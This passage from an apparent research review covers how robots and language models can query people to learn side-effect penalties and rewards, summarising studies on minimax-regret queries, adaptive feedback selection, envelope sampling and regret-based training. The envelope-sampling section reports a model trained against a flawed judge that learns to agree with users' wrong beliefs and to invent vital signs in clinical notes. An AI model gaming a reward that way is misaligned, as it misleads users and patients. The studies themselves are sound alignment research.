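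A *dominating policy* is a plan that would be safely optimal under some division of the unknown features into free and locked. There are four in this example:

- cross the carpet
- move box 1 and open door 2
- move box 2 and open door 2
- walk around the boxes and open door 2

The *relevant features* are the unknown features that at least one of these plans changes. Here they are the carpet, box 1, box 2 and door 2. Box 3 and door 3 are irrelevant because the best plan never changes either of them, whatever the user says about the other features, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

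Checking every division would be slow, since even three boxes, three doors and a carpet allow 2⁷, or 128, of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore build up the list of plans gradually. The robot first plans as if it could change anything, and finds the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and plans again, and the new plan involves box 1 and door 2. Locking box 1 as well produces a plan that involves box 2. The robot stops when locking further combinations of the features in these plans would produce no new plans.

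The robot can skip many combinations of locked features. If locking the carpet leads to a plan that changes only box 1 and door 2, then locking box 2 as well can't alter that plan. The four relevant features have 16 possible combinations, and the robot plans for only five of them. In the worst case, though, the number of plans it must compute still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

### One question about several features

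The robot in the 2018 paper already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. Its question can cover *k* features. In an example with *k* = 2 from slides by Zhang and colleagues, the robot asks whether it may move box 1 or box 2, and the user allows only box 1.

The robot has no probabilities for the possible answers, so it judges a question by its *maximum regret*. This is the most the robot could lose, under any division of the features into free and locked, by asking this question instead of the best other question of the same size. The *minimax-regret query* is the question with the smallest maximum regret.

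The slides illustrate this with three carpets. A route over carpets 1 and 2 has a cost of 0, or 1 if the robot steps around carpet 2. A route over carpet 3 has a cost of 10. The only route the robot knows to be safe avoids all three carpets and has a cost of 20.

| Carpets in the question | Worst case | Cost after this question | Cost after the best question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
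| 1 and 2 | only carpet 3 is free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | only carpets 1 and 2 are free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | only carpets 1 and 2 are free | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A greedy method looks for the plan that would improve most on the current one and asks about the features this plan changes. In this example, it asks about carpets 1 and 2, because the robot loses no reward by crossing both. But if the user forbids both, the robot learns nothing it can use. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 is better because it covers two separate routes, and the robot loses little by not knowing about carpet 2.

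With many features, there are too many possible questions to check one by one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot can safely ignore some of them, for two reasons.

The robot can ignore features that couldn't lead to a better question than those it is already considering. Suppose there are 50 routes, each crossing one carpet and each longer than the last, and the robot may ask about two carpets. If it asks about the first two, the worst case is that only the third may be crossed. If it asks about any other pair from the first three, the worst case is that the carpet it left out may be crossed. None of these worst cases involves carpets 4 to 50, so the robot can compare three pairs instead of 1,225.

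The worst case for one question can also rule out others. Suppose the worst case for asking about carpets 1 and 2 is that only carpet 3 is free. Then any other question that leaves out carpet 3 is at least as bad. In some layouts neither shortcut helps, and the robot has to check every question.

### The 2018 trials

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 6×6 grid to reach a switch in the opposite corner. They ran 1,500 trials, each with 10 carpets placed at random. The robot lost no reward for entering a carpeted cell but lost a random amount between 0 and 1 for entering any other cell, so it usually preferred carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. The robot could ask one question about *k* carpets before it moved.

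The minimax method always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, and did so faster than a search through every question about relevant carpets. How much it improved on the other methods depended on how selective the robot had to be:

- When *k* was small, the greedy method often found the best question too. It did worse as *k* grew, because it committed to features too early.
- When *k* was close to 10, every method did well, since the question covered nearly all the carpets.
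- When there were fewer relevant carpets than *k*, even a random choice among the relevant carpets was optimal, because the question could include all of them. A random choice among all the carpets could still miss some.
- The gap was widest with *k* = 4 and all 10 carpets relevant, where there are 210 possible questions.

This comparison favours the minimax method, because the researchers scored each question by the quantity it minimises. They also measured average regret, using a fixed probability that the user would call a carpet free. The minimax questions again beat the greedy ones unless that probability was very low or very high. If the user almost always refuses, hardly any question helps, and if she almost always agrees, the greedy method does well because its optimistic assumption is usually right.

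Every method that queried the human included the same number of carpets in its query. The trials therefore show how much a well-chosen query improves the plan, but not how many queries it saves.

### Proving that a safe plan exists, or that none does

The second paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), measures how many questions the robot asks. The robot starts with no safe plan and a probability that each unknown feature is free to change. It asks about one feature at a time and tries to keep the expected number of questions low. It stops when it either finds a safe plan or determines that none exists, in which case it tells the user.

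The smallest example has two routes to a switch. The paper only numbers the example's features, so this section gives them household names to make them easier to follow. Both routes dirty a rug, the upper route also moves a box, and the lower route also opens a door. A potted plant stands on neither route, so it is irrelevant.

The robot can use two lists. The first gives the set of features that each plan would change, here {rug, box} and {rug, door}. If every set on this list contains a locked feature, no plan is safe. The second gives the minimal sets of features that would block every plan if locked together, here {rug} and {box, door}. If every set on this list contains a free feature, at least one plan is safe, because the locked features don't block every plan.

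Finding each proof is a *set-cover problem*, in which one chooses items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. The robot's version is harder than usual because the robot can choose which feature to ask about but not whether the answer is "free" or "locked". It also doesn't know in advance which of the two proofs is possible.

### Why the order of questions matters

Suppose the rug has a 50% chance of being free, and the box and the door 60% each. A simple approach is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask first about whichever of its features is most likely to be free. Both plans have a 30% chance of being safe, so the robot asks about the box or the door before the rug, even though the best order starts with the rug.

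| Order | Answers | Probability | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug first | rug locked | 0.50 | 1 |
| | rug free, box free | 0.30 | 2 |
| | rug free, box locked, then the door | 0.20 | 3 |
| Likeliest plan first | box free, then the rug | 0.60 | 2 |
| | box locked, door locked | 0.16 | 2 |
| | box locked, door free, then the rug | 0.24 | 3 |

The first order takes 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average, and the second takes 2.24. Asking about the rug first is better because both routes need it, so the robot can stop after one question if the rug is locked.

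Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to find such orders without comparing them all. The *set-cover heuristic* scores each feature by how much progress the robot can expect to make on both lists by asking about it. The score is the probability that the feature is free times the share of blocking groups that contain it, plus the probability that it is locked times the share of plans that change it. The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The box and the door each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with the rug.

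This heuristic gives both proofs equal weight, even when one of them is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the rug has a 90% chance of being free, and the box and the door 10% each. The chance that a safe plan exists is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²), or about 17%. The set-cover heuristic still asks about the rug first, because that question scores 0.55 against 0.5, and it needs 2.71 questions on average.

The *inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic* estimates, for each possible answer, how many more questions it would take to prove that a safe plan exists and how many to prove that none does. It weights these estimates by the probability of each case. It asks about the box and then the door. Both are locked 81% of the time, and those two answers prove that no plan is safe. The heuristic asks 2.09 questions on average.

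Progress on each list is adaptively submodular, so greedy selection would be close to optimal if the robot knew which proof to aim for. But the robot doesn't know this, and neither heuristic has a proven limit on how many extra questions the robot might ask.

### Trials with 10 to 14 carpets

Zhang and colleagues tested the heuristics on 6×6 grids with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. For each carpet, they randomly drew a probability between 0 and 1 that it was free. Their chart shows that the robot asked roughly 1.5 to 3 questions on average. Even with 14 carpets, it typically asked about no more than roughly a fifth of them.

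Both heuristics came close to the best possible average and did better than the simpler rules. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic was slightly closer and took slightly longer to compute. The exact method took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets because it evaluates every state of knowledge the robot could reach. Each relevant carpet may be free, locked or still unknown, so there can be up to 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, such states.

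A second set of trials kept the number of carpets at 14 and varied how likely they were to be free. Rules that aimed at only one of the two proofs did well when that proof was likely to succeed. The two proposed heuristics stayed close to the best average throughout. On 10×10 grids with 40 carpets, where the exact method was too slow to run, the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closest to an oracle that had every answer in advance and asked only the questions needed for the proof.

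None of the methods in these trials asked about carpets at random, so the trials don't show how many fewer questions a selective robot asks than one that chooses at random. They only allow a comparison with asking about every carpet, and part of that reduction comes from skipping the irrelevant carpets.

### Acting safely without knowing the whole penalty

In the example with the rug, identifying the whole penalty always takes four questions, one for each feature. Finding a safe plan, or proving that none exists, takes 1.7 questions on average. The robot can stop early because some of the remaining disagreements don't affect its plan. Once it learns that the rug is locked, it knows that it can't safely reach the switch, whatever the user thinks about the box, the door or the plant.

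Choosing questions by expected information gain about the penalty ignores whether the answers could change the plan. If the plant has a 50% chance of being free, a reliable answer about it yields one bit, as much as an answer about the rug and slightly more than one about the box. But no answer about the plant could change the plan. Similarly, if the tidying robot's work today involves none of its 40 disagreement states, it can leave all four of its rules open and ask nothing.

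Studies of general rewards, rather than side effects, have found the same difference. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, simulated planning problems with 50 unknown rewards, each known only to lie within some range. One method asked about rewards that mattered to the current plan or to the plan that might beat it by the most. It found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards unresolved. Another method, which always halved the widest range, cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but was slower to find good plans because it learned less about the rewards that mattered to the choice of plan.

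*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that can collect food for someone but has time for only a few steps. Both of its plausible plans collect a cherry and neither collects a pear, so it needs to ask only two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of four. The paper's method measures information gain about the difference in value between plausible plans, instead of about the reward itself.

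In a simulated task where a swimming robot had to stop at a goal, the method's plans fell short of the best plan by 2.4 points after 20 questions, compared with 11.8 points for random questions. But random questions did better in a few standard movement tasks. The method also took much more computing time, about 40 hours on the swimming task compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

### When there are too many plans to list

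Both of Zhang, Durfee and Singh's methods start by listing the dominating policies, and that list can grow exponentially. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) ran the 2018 method with *k* = 2 on a set of grid tasks, with every feature unknown. The method solved none of them within 30 minutes.

Their own method also concerns side effects, but it doesn't require making the list. It starts from the reward the user wrote and the user's picture of the world, which may be wrong. The user presumably doesn't mind the robot entering any state that an optimal plan in that picture would visit, but other states might be forbidden. The robot looks for a plan in the real world that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and still reaches every state the user might want it to visit. If there isn't one, it asks only about the states that prevent such a plan.

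On 11×11 grids, which have 121 states to ask about, the method needed an average of 2.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task. The largest problems took under four minutes. The method assumes that the robot knows how the user pictures the world, which is a strong assumption for a household user.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot could also work from an incomplete list. In the 10×10 trials, it spent at most five seconds building its lists before choosing a question. A poor list can lead to poor questions but not to an unsafe plan, because the robot treats every unknown feature as locked when it acts.

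### Given, understood and independent features

Someone has to supply the features, and the user has to understand them as the robot does. Suppose the robot asks whether it may move a box, and the user agrees, thinking of a push of a few inches. If the robot's feature is "the box has moved", that answer also permits it to push the box down the stairs. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, say that designing questions people can interpret is largely an open problem. They also class the 2018 method as one for side effects that are predictable, irreversible and avoidable. The robot would never ask about an effect that its model leaves out, such as tiles cracking under a rug.

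Both papers also assume the answers are correct. In the rug example, suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. When the user says the rug and the box are both free, the chance that both really are is 0.90 × 0.93, or about 84%. Roughly one in six of the plans the robot considered safe would then do something she minds.

The most important assumption for the running example is independence, meaning that an answer about one carpet gives no information about the others. The tidying robot learns much more from each answer, because an objection to moving the glass jug counts against the blue and guest rules for every object in the house. If it treated its 40 mixed events as unrelated, it might have to ask about all of them, even though two questions would separate its four rules.

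Independence does have an advantage, because a robot that never generalises can't apply a false rule, such as the blue rule, to other objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where the robot knows that some features go together. If all the boxes have the same status, it can ask about only one. The tidying robot could go further by keeping its list of rules and asking only when the surviving rules would lead to different plans, though neither paper tests that combination.

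### A new task

A question the robot skips for one task may matter for a later one. Suppose the householder says that the rug is locked, and the robot stops after that one question. The next day she wants it to fetch something from behind the potted plant. The robot knows nothing about the plant, the box or the door, so it has to work out the relevant features again and ask more questions.

If her preferences stay the same and the robot remembers her answers, postponing questions doesn't increase the total. The robot asks about each feature at most once, so even if later tasks involve all four features, it asks four questions, the same number as if it had asked them all on the first day. But she may be unavailable when it needs an answer. If she is asleep when the new task starts, the robot has to treat the plant as locked, and may take a detour or fail to do the job.

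Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which looks for a good plan in one environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward that works in others. They suggest choosing questions that lead to good plans across a range of environments. For a household robot, that could mean asking now about features that later tasks are likely to involve.

Learning the preferences themselves avoids the problem but requires more questions at the start. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare hypothetical results of a transplant system, whether or not any current policy could achieve them. The patients, the supply of donor hearts and the available policies may all change, and preferences learned this way can still be used to judge new policies. The method took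 about 40 comparisons per person, which may be reasonable for a national transplant policy but is a lot to ask of someone who only wants a switch turned off.

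## Feedback simulations: choosing the states in which to learn a penalty

The robots in the carpet simulations learned nothing about one carpet from an answer about another. A robot that works all over a house can't ask about every object, so it has to generalise, and what it learns depends on which states it asks about. *Adaptive feedback selection*, a method designed for side effects, lets the robot choose both those states and the kind of answer to request.

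### One round of questions

In the vase simulation that Anand and Saisubramanian use, a robot crosses a grid where breaking a vase is a mild side effect on carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. The robot starts by assuming that nothing it does is harmful. It then repeats five steps until it runs out of budget:

1. Group the states into clusters with similar features. Here the features are whether a cell has a vase and whether it has carpet.
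2. Weight each cluster by how wrong the robot's predictions proved there in the last round. In the first round, all clusters have equal weight.
3. Sample states at random from each cluster, taking more from clusters with more weight and at least one from each.
4. Choose a feedback format, such as approval or a demonstration, and ask about all the sampled states in that format.
5. If the person replies, add the labels to the record and retrain the classifier that predicts side effects.

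Suppose the robot samples ten states per round, and its average error was 0 for cells without vases, 0.2 for vases on carpet and 0.6 for vases on hard floor. The weights are then 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The robot samples one cell without a vase, two with vases on carpet and seven with vases on hard floor.

Querying at least one state per cluster could help the tidying robot a great deal. Its 1,000 events contain only four combinations of features: all four, none, those of the jug and those of the blue glass bowl. With four clusters, the first round would include a jug and a bowl, the two questions that separate the robot's rules. Random labelling would take about 75 questions to do the same. With only two clusters, the jugs and bowls would share clusters with ordinary objects and would rarely be chosen. Using more clusters also generally reduced the damage in the simulations.

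### False labels from truthful answers

The formats differ in how much they reveal. With *approval*, the person says whether an action is acceptable, and with *annotated approval* she also says how bad an unacceptable one is. With a *correction*, she stops the robot and shows it a better action, and with an *annotated correction* she also gives the severity. She can also *rank* two actions or *demonstrate* a safe one. In one simulation, the robot used recordings of where people looked.

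Without a severity rating, the robot records every unacceptable action as severe. Suppose every route to the goal breaks a vase, and the person disapproves whether the vase is on carpet or hard floor. The robot gives both a penalty of 10 and takes the shorter route, even if that means breaking the vase on hard floor.

Some feedback formats also produce false labels even when the person makes no mistake. If one of four possible moves breaks a vase and she corrects that move by showing another, the robot labels her move acceptable and the other three severe, although two of them are harmless. If she ranks two harmless moves, the robot labels the lower-ranked one unacceptable. These labels could teach the robot to penalise harmless effects.

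In the simulations, corrections alone reduced damage with relatively little feedback, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. The order of formats also matters. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in the vase task, where some damage was unavoidable. A designer would find it hard to guess the better order beforehand, so the robot chooses a format in each round.

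### Why the format score divides by the information measure

The robot picks the format *f* with the highest score:

ψ(*f*) / (V(*f*) · C(*f*)) + √(log *t* / (*n*(*f*) + ε)),

where ψ is the chance that the person will reply in that format, C is its cost in effort, *t* is the number of the round, *n* is how often the robot has received that format, and ε is a small constant. The second term favours formats that the robot has seldom received.

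V is harder to interpret. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues call it information gain and say that the formula selects the most informative format. But the formula divides by V, so a format with more information gain would score lower. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, an earlier workshop paper (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), defines information gain as the inverse of the gap between the person's labels and the classifier's predictions. V is that gap, measured after retraining, so a low V means that the classifier has learned to reproduce the labels.

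The workshop paper gives demonstrations a 60% chance of a reply and a cost of 5, and annotated corrections a 65% chance and a cost of 6. The first term divides the chance of a reply by the product of the cost and V. If V is 0.4 for demonstrations and 0.2 for annotated corrections, this term is 0.30 for demonstrations and 0.54 for annotated corrections. Multiplying by V instead of dividing by it would give 0.05 and 0.02, which would reverse the choice.

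V can be low even when the robot has learned nothing. If the person approves ten moves that the classifier already considered harmless, V is zero and the score has no upper limit. V also starts at zero for every format, so a program needs to set a minimum value for V to avoid dividing by zero.

### A gap measured after the answers

In adaptive feedback selection, the robot calculates this measure after it receives the answers, by comparing them with what the classifier had predicted. It then asks more questions in the kinds of states where the classifier was wrong. The measure therefore differs from expected information gain, which a robot calculates before asking by averaging over the possible answers.

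The comparison uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the share of actions in a state with each severity label, *q* is the share that the classifier predicted, and the sum runs over the three severity levels. In an example from the 2026 version of the study, the classifier predicted that all four actions in a state were harmless, but the person's answer showed that one was severe. The shares are then *p* = (0.75, 0, 0.25) and *q* = (1, 0, 0). Taken literally, D is infinite, because the classifier gave severe effects a share of zero. Replacing each zero in *q* with 0.01 gives a D of about 0.60, and using 0.001 gives about 1.17, so the weights partly depend on a programming choice.

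Comparing shares also hides some mistakes. If moving left breaks a vase but the classifier predicts that moving right does, both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the gap is zero.

For the tidying robot, the bigger problem is that the gap measures how well one classifier fits the labels, and the blue rule fits all 960 ordinary events. The robot may also stop asking once the gap is small enough. In simulation, this stopping rule ended the questioning early without much extra damage. But a small gap doesn't rule out a different rule that fits the labels equally well.

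The classifier could probably be used to detect this ambiguity. It is a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data and usually limited to a few randomly chosen features at a time. When four features predict the label equally well, different trees are likely to rely on different ones. For the householder's jug, the trees using fragility or height would vote "penalise" and the others would vote "allow". The forest could therefore serve as a committee without extra training, but adaptive feedback selection uses only its final label.

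### Results in four simulated domains

The 2024 version of *Adaptive Querying* tests the method in four domains: the vase grid, a city where driving on grass causes damage, a box-pushing task and the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. Anand and Saisubramanian averaged the damage and the cost of finishing the task over 100 trials.

The simulations compared the method with a robot that ignored side effects, an "oracle" that knew the true penalties, and four other ways of asking for feedback. Three of these chose the feedback format differently, by taking the one that took the person the least effort, the one most likely to get a reply, or the one most informative under a model of how reliably the person answers. The fourth used the full method but sampled its states at random, so comparing the two shows most directly what choosing states adds.

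Adaptive feedback selection matched or outperformed the other learning methods. The 2026 version drops Freeway and tests budgets from 400 to 2,500. In its charts, adaptive feedback selection's average penalties are among the lowest and close to the oracle's, but the paper doesn't give the penalty reached at each budget. Each round uses up an amount of the budget set by the feedback format, however many states the robot asks about and whether or not the person replies, so the budgets can't be read as numbers of questions.

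The 2026 version does give the cost of finishing each task at a budget of 400:

| Robot | City driving | Vases | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Knows the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

In the city, the learning robot's cost was 26% higher than the oracle's. It may have been avoiding harmless places. The 2024 version gave costs of 49.2 for the city and 63.0 for the vases, so these figures may not be very stable.

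The simulations provide little evidence about spurious features, because the designers gave the classifier the features that mattered. In the vase task, the three possible combinations are no vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on a hard floor, which match the three severity levels exactly. The city task has the same structure, with concrete, dry grass and grass with puddles. Grouping the states into three clusters therefore nearly sorts them by severity before the robot asks anything. The vase task had no colour that always appeared with the vases, so the study doesn't test whether the robot could separate two perfectly correlated features.

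The answers were simulated too. The simulated person chose at random among the safe actions, favouring those that were better for the task, and never misread a scene or found a question strange.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

The 2026 version adds a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting obstacles. Each person used four variants of the method, in varying order. They first rated how likely they were to reply in each format and how much effort it took, and the robot used these ratings as its values for reply probability and effort.

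| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Format chosen using a model of human reliability | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Choosing states adaptively reduced the penalty by two-thirds compared with choosing them at random. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of states matters when real people answer. The advantage over the second method is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

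People didn't find the chosen states especially important. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot's choice of states matched their own judgement, and the full method averaged 3.14, below the midpoint. A robot may well need answers about states that seem unimportant to the person teaching it.

The workshop paper's simulations also assumed that approval took the most effort of any feedback format and demonstration the least, but participants rated them the other way around. A robot relying on that assumption would have asked for demonstrations too readily.

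The researchers decided in advance which collisions were severe, showed participants examples, and gave the robot a feature for fragility. The study therefore tested whether people could teach the robot a known rule, not whether the robot could learn which of several features people minded.

### Rare side effects in Freeway

In the Freeway data, about 300,000 states had no side effect and about 4,000 had a severe one. A classifier that always predicts "no side effect" would be right 98.7% of the time. The classifier trained on gaze data had high overall accuracy but correctly identified none of the severe side effects (an F1 score of zero).

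Disagreement states can be just as rare, which is a problem for both DivDis and random questioning. Clustering helps only if the robot describes its surroundings with the features that matter. Researchers have studied two other ways to find such states, one for language models and one for agents in mazes, but neither study is about side effects.

### Envelope sampling

Developers often train a language model to score highly with an automated judge because human reviews are too expensive. They may first have people label a few outputs and use the labels to correct the judge. If the labeled outputs come from the *base model*, before this training begins, they may include none of the rare outputs that the judge overrates. Training can then make those overrated outputs common.

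*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) models training as multiplying each output's probability by e^(β × score) and rescaling, where β is the strength of training. Suppose the base model gives a bad answer 3% of the time, the judge scores it one point above the good answer, and β is 4. Training then multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability to 63%.

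They prove that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most

(β/2) × coverage × remaining error.

The remaining error is the variance of the corrected judge's mistakes on the kinds of outputs that people labelled. *Coverage* is the largest ratio, across outputs, of how often training might produce an output to how often people see it. Here it is at least 0.63/0.03, or about 21, if the labelled outputs come from the base model.

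To reduce this ratio, *envelope sampling* takes the highest probability each output could have under any plausible reward and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the true reward might favour either the bad answer by one point, as the judge does, or the good answer by one point. The highest probabilities are then about 0.63 for the bad answer and 1 for the good one. After rescaling, the bad answer makes up 39% of the questions put to people, and coverage falls from 21 to about 1.6.

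The developers can train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge, sample its outputs and accept some of them, favouring the less likely ones. If they didn't favour less likely outputs, the accepted ones might mostly repeat one mistake, and the developers could miss others.

In one test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time at first, and 37.7% after training against the uncorrected judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge with labels from either the base model or the envelope:

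| Source of labels | Error after 256 labels | Error after 58 different labels | Draws needed for all 116 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | over 33% | 36.9% | over 14,000 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 19.4% | 450 |

The contrast between 14,000 and 450 overstates how much human effort the method would save. There were only 116 different answers to label, and most of the 14,000 draws repeated an answer that already had a label. A sensible program would reuse the earlier label. Envelope sampling still reduced the error much faster per distinct answer labeled, but both methods reached the same result once they had labels for all 116.

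The second test used a more realistic task, writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, even when they included invented vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Three or more invented vital signs appeared in 1.6% of the base model's notes, so a random sample of eight would include at least one such note about 12% of the time. After training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the base model and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

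The trivia test used known answers as labels, and the clinical test used a language model in place of physicians, so no person labelled anything in either test. The method assumes that the labels are correct and that the true reward isn't too far from the judge's, which the researchers concede usually can't be verified.

A household robot could use the same idea by planning in simulation with its current penalty and asking the householder about the side effects of its plans. If it had learned the blue rule, its plans might push the clear glass jug aside, and she could object before the robot did so in her house. It would be less likely to learn that she didn't mind it moving a blue plastic bucket, because its plans would avoid the bucket.

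### Searching for situations with high regret

The mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' example could learn to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. They look for training situations that separate such a *proxy goal* from the true one by using *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, because it misses the reward. The researchers therefore don't need to know what the proxy goal is to search for these situations.

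The experiments compared ordinary training, which samples mazes at random, with two kinds of regret-based training. One stores mazes with high estimated regret and replays them. The other also edits stored mazes to make new ones. The share of mazes that separated the goals was zero in some experiments and ranged from 0.001% to 10% in the others.

In two of the three environments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of mazes separated the goals, while in the third, 1% was enough. If penalties behave like these goals, the tidying robot's 4% would have been too few in the first two environments. With the cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%. The editing method, when given exact regret values, did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of such mazes.

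If no maze separates the goals, there is nothing to replay. Editing can still help, but only if it can create a maze that does, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. For the tidying robot, an equivalent edit would be to put the householder's jug on the guest's shelf.

Regret can also be hard to estimate. In an environment with keys and chests, the researchers estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved so far. The agent seldom did well by chance in the mazes that separated the goals, so this estimate was too low. As a result, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

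These methods require an agent that can train in the unusual situations with a reliable reward, which the tidying robot doesn't have. It can't calculate its regret for moving the jug without knowing whether the householder minds, and the query is meant to find that out.

The robot could instead calculate regret under each surviving penalty hypothesis, much as the minimax-regret robot did for carpets. Suppose it follows the blue rule and takes a six-step route that moves the jug, when a detour would take eight steps. If the fragile rule is true and the penalty is 10, steps plus penalty come to 16 for the shorter route and 8 for the detour, so the regret is 8. The robot could search for household scenes where at least one hypothesis gives a high regret, and ask about those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't test this. Adaptive feedback selection and envelope sampling don't do it either, since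 each corrects a single classifier or judge instead of training several to disagree. The search would need a good simulator of the house, and the householder would have to judge scenes that had never happened.

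## Robot and human studies: which questions reveal the feature a person objects to

A robot that has found a disagreement state can show it to the householder and ask her to judge it. It could also ask her which of two outcomes is worse, whether ownership matters to her, or why she objected last time. Researchers have tried several of these questions on real people, mostly while teaching robots to drive, pour or carry a cup. The robots were learning general rewards and skills, so the results apply to side-effect penalties only by inference, except where a task involved a side effect.

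### Spurious features in learned rewards

*Causal confusion* means that a model relies on a spurious feature. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied it in rewards learned from choices between behaviours. Irrelevant features, mistaken choices and a partial view of the situation all made the learned reward more likely to be wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the result *reward confusion*.

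Tien and colleagues also found that agents optimising a wrong reward tended to leave the situations the reward had been trained on. Their behaviour then scored high on the learned reward but low on the true one. The tidying robot's rules disagree on only 4% of the pool, but a robot that plans with the wrong rule may seek out exactly those cases.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) gives a simple example. A language model had to give the highest score to the odd one out in each list of five foods. In one set of training lists, four items were always fruits and the fifth never was. "Prefer what doesn't belong" and "prefer what isn't a fruit" fit these lists equally well, but they rank the items differently in a list of four vegetables and an apple.

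When the researchers tested such models on lists built around a different category, the models picked the right item 31.8% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that had learned only "not a fruit" would do worse than guessing, because it would be wrong whenever the odd item was a fruit and right one time in five otherwise. Its accuracy would be 15% if the odd item came equally often from each of the other four categories. The models had therefore probably learned a mixture of the two rules. Their accuracy ranged from 9.1% for models trained on fruits and tested on snacks to 70.8% for those trained on vegetables and tested on fruits.

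### Using unlabelled data instead of questions

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, raised the average to 55.9% without any new labels, and it helped in all 20 combinations of training and test category. It needs unlabelled examples from the new category. The language model turns each example into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and two heads use it:

- The reward head learns to prefer the right answers in the labelled lists.
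- The critic head learns to tell labelled lists from unlabelled ones.

The model then adjusts its embeddings so that the critic can no longer distinguish the two sets, while the reward head still has to fit the labels. Training discourages an embedding that records "this is a fruit" because it reveals which set a list came from. Recording "this is unlike the others" doesn't reveal the set, since every list contains one such item.

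Making the labelled and unlabelled sets look alike doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right rule. Wu and Choudhury concede that if the labelled lists contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the unlabelled ones four vegetables and a fruit, the model could match the two sets and still learn "not a fruit". They suggest using more varied unlabelled data.

DIAL would probably not help the tidying robot. It discourages the use of features that distinguish the labelled record from the pool, and none of the four features does this. If half of the record and half of the ordinary events involve objects with all four features, blue objects are about equally common in both. A network could then follow the blue rule without giving the critic a way to distinguish the record from the pool.

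### Guessing what the person had in mind

Another way to avoid asking questions is to have a language model guess the person's purpose. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, gave a model examples of behaviour a person preferred and examples from the same scenes that the person didn't prefer, and asked what purpose would explain the difference. The model might answer "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics" where a simpler learner would conclude "avoid coffee above the laptop".

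When the robot meets a new object, the language model decides whether the object plays the same role for that purpose as one from training. If so, the robot scores the new object as if it were the old one. If not, the robot treats the new object as irrelevant. The learned reward stays the same in both cases.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with over 50 new objects, measuring how often it correctly predicted which of two trajectories the person would prefer. One task involved a side effect: the robot had to keep liquids away from things that water would damage. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on that task and on sweeping up around a spill, and by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer. The competing methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or by asking a language model without giving it a purpose. Matching by name confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush.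 GIFT also chose suitable objects in two tasks on a physical arm.

GIFT's guess can be too broad or too narrow, and the robot cannot hold back when the guess is doubtful. Amin and colleagues leave confidence estimates and follow-up questions to future work. For the tidying robot, a language model would probably pick fragility, because people often mind breakages. But a householder who thinks it rude to touch a guest's belongings would have left the same record.

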